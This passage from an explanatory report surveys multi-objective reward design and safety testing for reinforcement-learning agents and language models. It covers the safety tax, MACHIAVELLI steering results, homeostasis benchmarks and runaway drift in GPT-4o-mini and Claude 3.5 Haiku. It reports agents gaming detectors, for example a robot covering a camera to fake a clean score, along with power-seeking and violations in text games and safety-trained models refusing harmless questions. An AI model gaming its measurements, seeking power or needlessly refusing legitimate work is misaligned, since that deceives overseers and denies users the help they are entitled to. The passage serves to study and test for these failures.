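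The results also seem to vary a lot between training runs. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the combined score was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, fell to 1.66 at 0.5, rose to 2.38 at 1 and fell to 1.77 at 5. A smooth effect of τ is unlikely to produce that pattern. Developers who want harmlessness to act as a limit would need to exempt it from the mask.

### How much capability safety training costs

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm, such as mathematics, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured it in October 2026 on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives their results for two models. Its columns of figures show, in order, the average share of harmful answers over three tests, the share of harmless questions the model refused, and the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

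| Model and training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, original | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| Trained on refusals | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| GRPO | 13.0% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| Beacon | 8.2% | 0.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Trained on refusals | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
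| Beacon | 2.1% | 1.2% | 80.6% |

GRPO cut the DeepSeek model's harmful answers by three quarters, but the model refused a quarter of harmless questions and its reasoning accuracy fell by more than four points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose with every method in the table. The effect of safety training on accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

Beacon is the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose. It avoided most of the trade-off on both models, and its reward rule for different types of prompt is only one part of it. The other parts deal with a weakness of GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If all the answers to a prompt are equally harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each answer is safe with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

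1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With eight answers, the chance that they don't all get the same safety score is 99% if *p*, the probability that an answer is safe, is 0.5, but only 8% if *p* is 0.01. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it is most dangerous. GDPO doesn't solve this, because normalising the safety reward separately still gives zero when every answer has the same score.

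Beacon adds examples of safe answers for the model to imitate, so it can learn even when all its own answers are harmful. It also discards the answers that differ least within each group and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. Without that penalty and the reward rule, Qwen3-8B refused 14.4% of harmless questions instead of 1.2%.

The results were similar when GPT-6 or human annotators judged the answers. However, on HarmBench, one of the three harm tests, the DeepSeek model gave harmful answers more often after Beacon (20.9%) than after GRPO (18.8%). The comparison with GRPO may also overstate Beacon's advantage. Discarding similar answers alone cut Qwen3-8B's average error rate from 15.5% to 5.2%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a step that adds no new information, so the plain version of GRPO may have been poorly tuned or different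 in some other way.

These experiments suggest that developers can avoid much of the safety tax, but separating the rewards isn't enough by itself. Beacon combines its scores with a simple rule, and its gains came largely from changing what the model learns from. The main tests of RACO and PLC covered helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show whether either method protects mathematical or programming ability.

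### What is known about laboratory practice

Researchers have also applied David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem to language models with several rewards. The theorem covers repeated games in which a player receives a list of payoffs each round. It gives the conditions under which the player can steer the average list into a target set, whatever the opponent does. For a language model, the target could be an average helpfulness of at least 7 with an average harm of at most 1. In each round, an algorithm finds the point in the target closest to the current average and chooses an action that moves the average towards it.

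Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, writes that widely deployed RLHF pipelines "are not implemented as approachability algorithms". Paxton explains that the guarantee of Blackwell's approachability theorem wouldn't carry over to them because it assumes a convex target set and exact best responses, whereas developers train neural networks with approximate estimates of value.

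The explanation of what the theorem can guarantee is sound, but it does not show what companies do. Paxton cites no document from a laboratory to support the claim about deployed systems, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The claim is also narrow, because a company could keep several rewards separate without using Blackwell's algorithm, as Dai and colleagues did.

Dai and colleagues say that reports from OpenAI on GPT-4 and from Anthropic describe attacking the models to find safety-related prompts, then adding those prompts to RLHF. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as a case where developers had to balance separate rewards by hand. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When they used that version to train a small model to use tools, the model never learned the required output format.

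The DeepSeek detail is about how the algorithm scales rewards, not how the company weighs safety against helpfulness. None of these accounts gives the weights, limits or rules that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use to combine the two in their current models.

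## Testing the agent and recognising failure

A rising training reward shows only that the agent is getting better at earning that reward, so the designer needs other tests to find out whether the agent is safe. The five tests below work best in order because the later ones use measurements set up in the earlier ones.

### Five tests

Testing should start with a measure the agent never trained on, like the hidden score in Doors, to show what the rewards left out. The measure should come from a different source than the safety component, such as human inspectors if the component relies on a camera, or it may repeat the component's mistakes. It also must not influence the designer's choices. A designer who trains 50 agents and keeps the one with the best hidden score has indirectly trained on that score, and needs a new measure to test that agent.

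The detector needs testing too. Singh and colleagues ran theirs on a policy that never attacks, which should register no kills, and on one that always attacks, which should register many. The detector passed both tests, but it misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's slot in the game's records during the same step. It also counts killing a distant archer as unprovoked, because it measures distance rather than threat.

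The next step is to log each reward component separately. Two agents could both have a total reward of 40, one by earning 40 from the task with no penalty and the other by earning 50 and losing 10 for doing harm. Only the separate totals show which one did harm. It also helps to log the results of reference agents for comparison. A random agent shows what can be earned without any skill, and a hand-written program can show that a good score is possible. An agent trained only on the task shows how strongly the task reward encourages breaking the rules. Without that last comparison, Singh and colleagues might have credited their methods for good conduct in Proportional Force, where even an agent with no ethical component hardly ever broke the rule.

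The designer should then multiply one component at a time by factors such as 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, retraining the agent each time. This shows which numbers the safe behaviour depends on, as it did for TLO-A and SFELLA. Smaller changes show the margin for error. In Doors, for example, a safety weight of 3 works at the original scale, but the agent leaves the doors open once the task reward is multiplied by more than 1.5. If the utility function is curved, the designer should also add a constant to each component, because moving the zero point can change the agent's choice.

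Repeated training also shows whether a good result was luck. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes experiments in which a learning algorithm did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. If one trained agent in 20 fails, a study with three training runs has an 86% chance of missing the problem. A study would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

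The designer should then check the worst episodes as well as the mean, because the Craftax agents with similar average returns differed mainly in their worst tenth of episodes. The designer should also read the logs of some of those episodes, since a count of ten violations doesn't show whether they came from a single mistake or a recurring behaviour. Even if an agent never fails in 2,400 independent test episodes, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in 800, at the 95% confidence level.

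Finally, the designer can change the environment by rearranging the map, lengthening the episodes, increasing the reward for misbehaving or replacing a sensor. This shows whether the agent learned to avoid harm in general or only a route that happens to be safe. In one of Pihlakas's gridworlds, the agent has to reach food without stepping on dangerous tiles. One version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 16.9 points when the map never changed and −1.0 when every episode had a new map. A random agent scored −1.2 and hand-written rules 19.9, so testing only on the fixed map would have made the algorithm look nearly as good as the rules.

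### Signs of failure

| Failure | Signs in the logs | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Few violations, but a task return no better than a random agent's | Check whether hand-written rules can do the job safely |
| It buys task reward with many small harms | A high task return and frequent harms, each too small to cross a threshold | Add up the harm over many episodes |
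| It satisfies the detector but not the intent | The safety component improves while the hidden measure gets worse | Use a second, different detector and have people inspect some episodes |
| It is safe only at the tuned scale | Nothing unusual at the original settings | Rescale each component slightly and retrain |
| It pursues one objective and neglects the rest | One component keeps growing while the others stall | Plot each component over time within single episodes |

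Small harms are easy to miss because no single step looks wrong. A delivery robot that scratches a door frame on every trip never causes an incident worth reporting, but after 1,000 trips someone has to replace the frame.

Thresholds sometimes cause an agent to do nothing, and this inaction is harder to judge. When no safe plan exists, an agent that stops and asks a person for help is behaving well. But if hand-written rules can do the job safely, an agent that does nothing has failed to learn it. Inaction can also do harm, for instance when a care robot never brings a patient's medicine.

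### AI Safety Gridworlds and MACHIAVELLI

In 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that helped establish the practice of scoring agents on a hidden measure. Pihlakas extended its code to handle several objectives and several agents, and criticises the original because its maps never change and its worlds are so simple that they arguably leave out essential objectives.

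MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests agents in stories instead of grids. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. Labels on the available actions mark ethical violations such as deception, stealing and killing. Other labels track power-seeking, for example through money or social influence, and harm to other characters' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran new measurements on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, which they chose because they cover the most kinds of harm. They wanted to steer an agent that had already finished training. They trained classifiers to estimate whether an action involves a particular harm, then mixed the classifiers' preferences with the agent's own:

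probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifiers' probability

With α = 0 the agent acts as trained, and with α = 1 the classifiers alone determine its actions. The table sets the random agent's violations and power-seeking at 100.

| Agent | Game points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only on game points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
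| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

The agent trained only on points committed 62% more violations than the random agent. Full steering removed the excess, but also everything the agent had learned about winning, so its points fell to the random agent's level.

On these figures, the agent trained with a penalty made a better trade-off than Mujtaba and colleagues' steering method, which they present as better aligned than the alternatives. The penalty-trained agent kept 93% of the points and avoided about nine tenths of the excess violations. Steering has the advantages that it doesn't require retraining and lets people choose which harm to target.

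Steering an agent away from one kind of harm does little to reduce the others. A random agent killed about twice as often as the agent steered fully away from killing. But the table's rows for steered agents appear to average over agents that each avoided a single kind of harm, and total violations in those rows stayed close to the random agent's level. Logging only killing would have made the steering look much more successful than it was.

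An agent that picks actions at random in games full of opportunities to do wrong scores 100, so that score also isn't a standard of good conduct.

### Homeostasis and resource sharing

Homeostasis means keeping a quantity within a healthy range, as the body does with water and blood sugar. Roland Pihlakas, a co-author of the SFELLA studies, built eight main benchmarks around homeostasis and related ideas, such as not exhausting a resource that regrows. In the homeostasis worlds, the agent loses points when its internal food level is too low or too high. Other versions add drink, then gold and silver. In the sharing world, two agents need the same food tile, and each earns a cooperation point when it lets the other eat.

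The agents move in an open area of five by five squares. Pihlakas trained each learning algorithm from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time, and tested every trained agent for 100 episodes of 400 steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, had only one practice episode and one test episode per world. The scores are averages on changing maps. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network.

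| World | Random | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −91.56 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −184.34 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one food tile | −87.45 | −87.34 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini learned almost perfectly to eat without limit, but did slightly worse than a random agent when they had to eat in moderation. Pihlakas designed the benchmarks partly to expose greed, so readers might naturally assume that these agents ate too much.

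The scores suggest inaction rather than greed. GPT-4o-mini scored −185.50 with food and drink, exactly twice its −92.75 with food alone. An agent that ignored both needs would produce that pattern, whereas an agent can't overeat and overdrink at the same time, because food and drink are on different tiles. On a fixed map, all three versions of another algorithm, A2C, also averaged exactly −185.50. These agents probably starved, and if so, the results provide little evidence about greed.

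The hand-written rules show that the homeostasis tasks are possible, but such rules aren't always a good upper limit on performance. In the world with regrowing food, they scored 0.64, while the random agent scored 9.04 because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map.

Standard versions of these learning algorithms take a single number as the reward, so they presumably learned from the sum of the components. The poor scores therefore don't show how an agent with a vector reward and a curved utility function would perform.

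### Language models that drifted towards one objective

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and kept the balancing problem. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in runs of 100 steps, ten for each task. At every step, the model read the current levels and its rewards as text, then replied with the amounts it wanted to consume or harvest. There were four tasks:

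- harvest a resource that grows back more slowly when little is left
- keep one level near its target despite random changes
- keep two independent levels near their targets
- divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

Both models largely succeeded with one level. With two, they often did well for dozens of steps and then began raising one level without limit. In one run, GPT-4o-mini added 15 units to the second level at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

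The same thing happened when the models had to divide units between two goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first gave the goals 3 and 7 units, but by step 11 it was giving everything to the first goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. With logarithmic rewards, one more unit at those totals would have earned seven times as much for the neglected goal as for the favoured one. In another run, GPT-4o-mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105, even though it was told that balancing them was beneficial.

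Averages can hide this failure. Those two runs average about 600 for the first goal and 630 for the second, which looks well balanced. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, recommend reading individual logs for this reason. They add that failures begin at different steps in different runs, so averaging also obscures when the behaviour changes.

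Pihlakas and colleagues also report that the models usually didn't recover once they started to fail. Recovery is slow in the two-level task because the model can only add to a level and has to wait for random changes to lower it. In the published extracts, those changes ranged from −7 to +5 per step. In the runaway cases, however, the model kept adding when it could have stopped.

The models lost reward by drifting, because in these tasks the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour the designers want. The drift therefore wasn't reward gaming. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, or followed a general tendency to maximise. Their training may also have added rewards together linearly, in which case a model can neglect one objective without lowering its total reward. A sequence such as 15,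 20, 25, 30 looks a lot like a model continuing a pattern, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study presents selected runs and gives no overall failure rates, so it doesn't establish how often the failures occur. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. They received the rewards only as text and never trained on them. The study does show that clear instructions and a separate reward for each objective don't guarantee balanced behaviour, and that a test of 20 steps could have missed the problem.

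### Whether several objectives make gaming harder

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Smith and colleagues argue, without testing this, that using several objectives can reduce the problem because each one limits the excesses of the others. For example, an agent told only to make people happy might keep them in a comfortable cage, but an objective for autonomy would count against that plan. Smith and colleagues also concede that failures may become harder to identify. Pihlakas makes the stronger claim, also without testing it, that gaming the score "should not be possible" in the homeostasis benchmarks because the scoring combines several objectives with concave functions.

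Whether the argument holds depends partly on how the agent combines the objectives. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 20 task points honestly, or fake 100 points while causing 5 points of damage. With an equally weighted sum, cheating scores 95 and honest work scores 20. With SFELLA, cheating scores ln 101 + 1 − e^5 ≈ −143 and honest work scores ln 21 ≈ 3, so the damage penalty is large enough to make cheating the worse option.

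But suppose the same camera measures both cleanliness and damage, and the robot covers the lens. The measured damage is then zero, so cheating scores 4.6 under SFELLA and the robot now cheats. Extra objectives help only if a trick that corrupts one measurement leaves the others accurate.

Even independent measures have limits, because training searches for whatever scores well. If each of three detectors misses 10% of bad behaviours, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. Among a million possible bad behaviours, that still leaves 1,000, and the agent has an incentive to find any that earn it more reward.

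Two experiments from 2026 show that multi-part rewards can go wrong in this way. Liu and colleagues trained a language model whose answers became shorter but less often correct. In the firefighter test by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, agents behaved terribly unless the algorithm also collected people's feedback on the agents' new behaviour. This suggests that fresh feedback mattered more than having two components.

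Neither experiment includes an otherwise identical agent with a single objective, so they don't show whether extra objectives make gaming rarer. Testing this directly would take little compute. Researchers could build a gridworld with a known loophole, train the same algorithm with one, two and four reward components, and compare the hidden scores. They would need to repeat the test with shared and separate sensors, and with a weighted sum and a curved function.

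### How many studies go beyond toy tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. They searched seven databases for work published before January 4, 2024 and found 605 results. They give the number of relevant papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another. Publications increased from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

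Changing the reward was the most common way to encode ethics. The review lists 22 papers that did this, eight that changed the policy, three that changed the value function and two that changed the learning objective. Some papers did more than one. Thirteen papers used multi-objective methods, and three used constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

Thirteen of the papers took their ethics from the values of human experts, 12 from rules, 11 from consequences and four from virtues. The count for consequences is doubtful, because Vishwanath and colleagues used that category by default for papers that didn't mention rules or norms. Many papers never stated an ethical theory, and most didn't specify who had decided what counted as right.

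The review sorts 34 papers by the setting they used:

| Setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Moving through a world with conflicting goals or values | 10 |
| Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| Avoiding forbidden states or choosing preferred ones | 6 |
| Moderately sophisticated simulations | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

One paper appears in two rows. The two sophisticated simulations modelled a smart electricity grid and a financial market. The original MACHIAVELLI paper, counted in the "other" row, also goes beyond toy tasks, so two is a slight undercount of such work, but the proportion is small either way.

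Vishwanath and colleagues also found that different research teams rarely used the same test. For example, all four papers on the Public Civility Game came from one team. Researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, which shows that a method has an effect but not that it works better than the alternatives.

Some later work does better on this point. Singh and colleagues compared four training methods in the same version of Craftax, and Mujtaba and colleagues compared steering with a training penalty on the same ten games. These environments were much richer than a small grid, but they were still games. Either a program could detect violations or people had labelled them in advance, and neither would be true for a robot in a real hospital.
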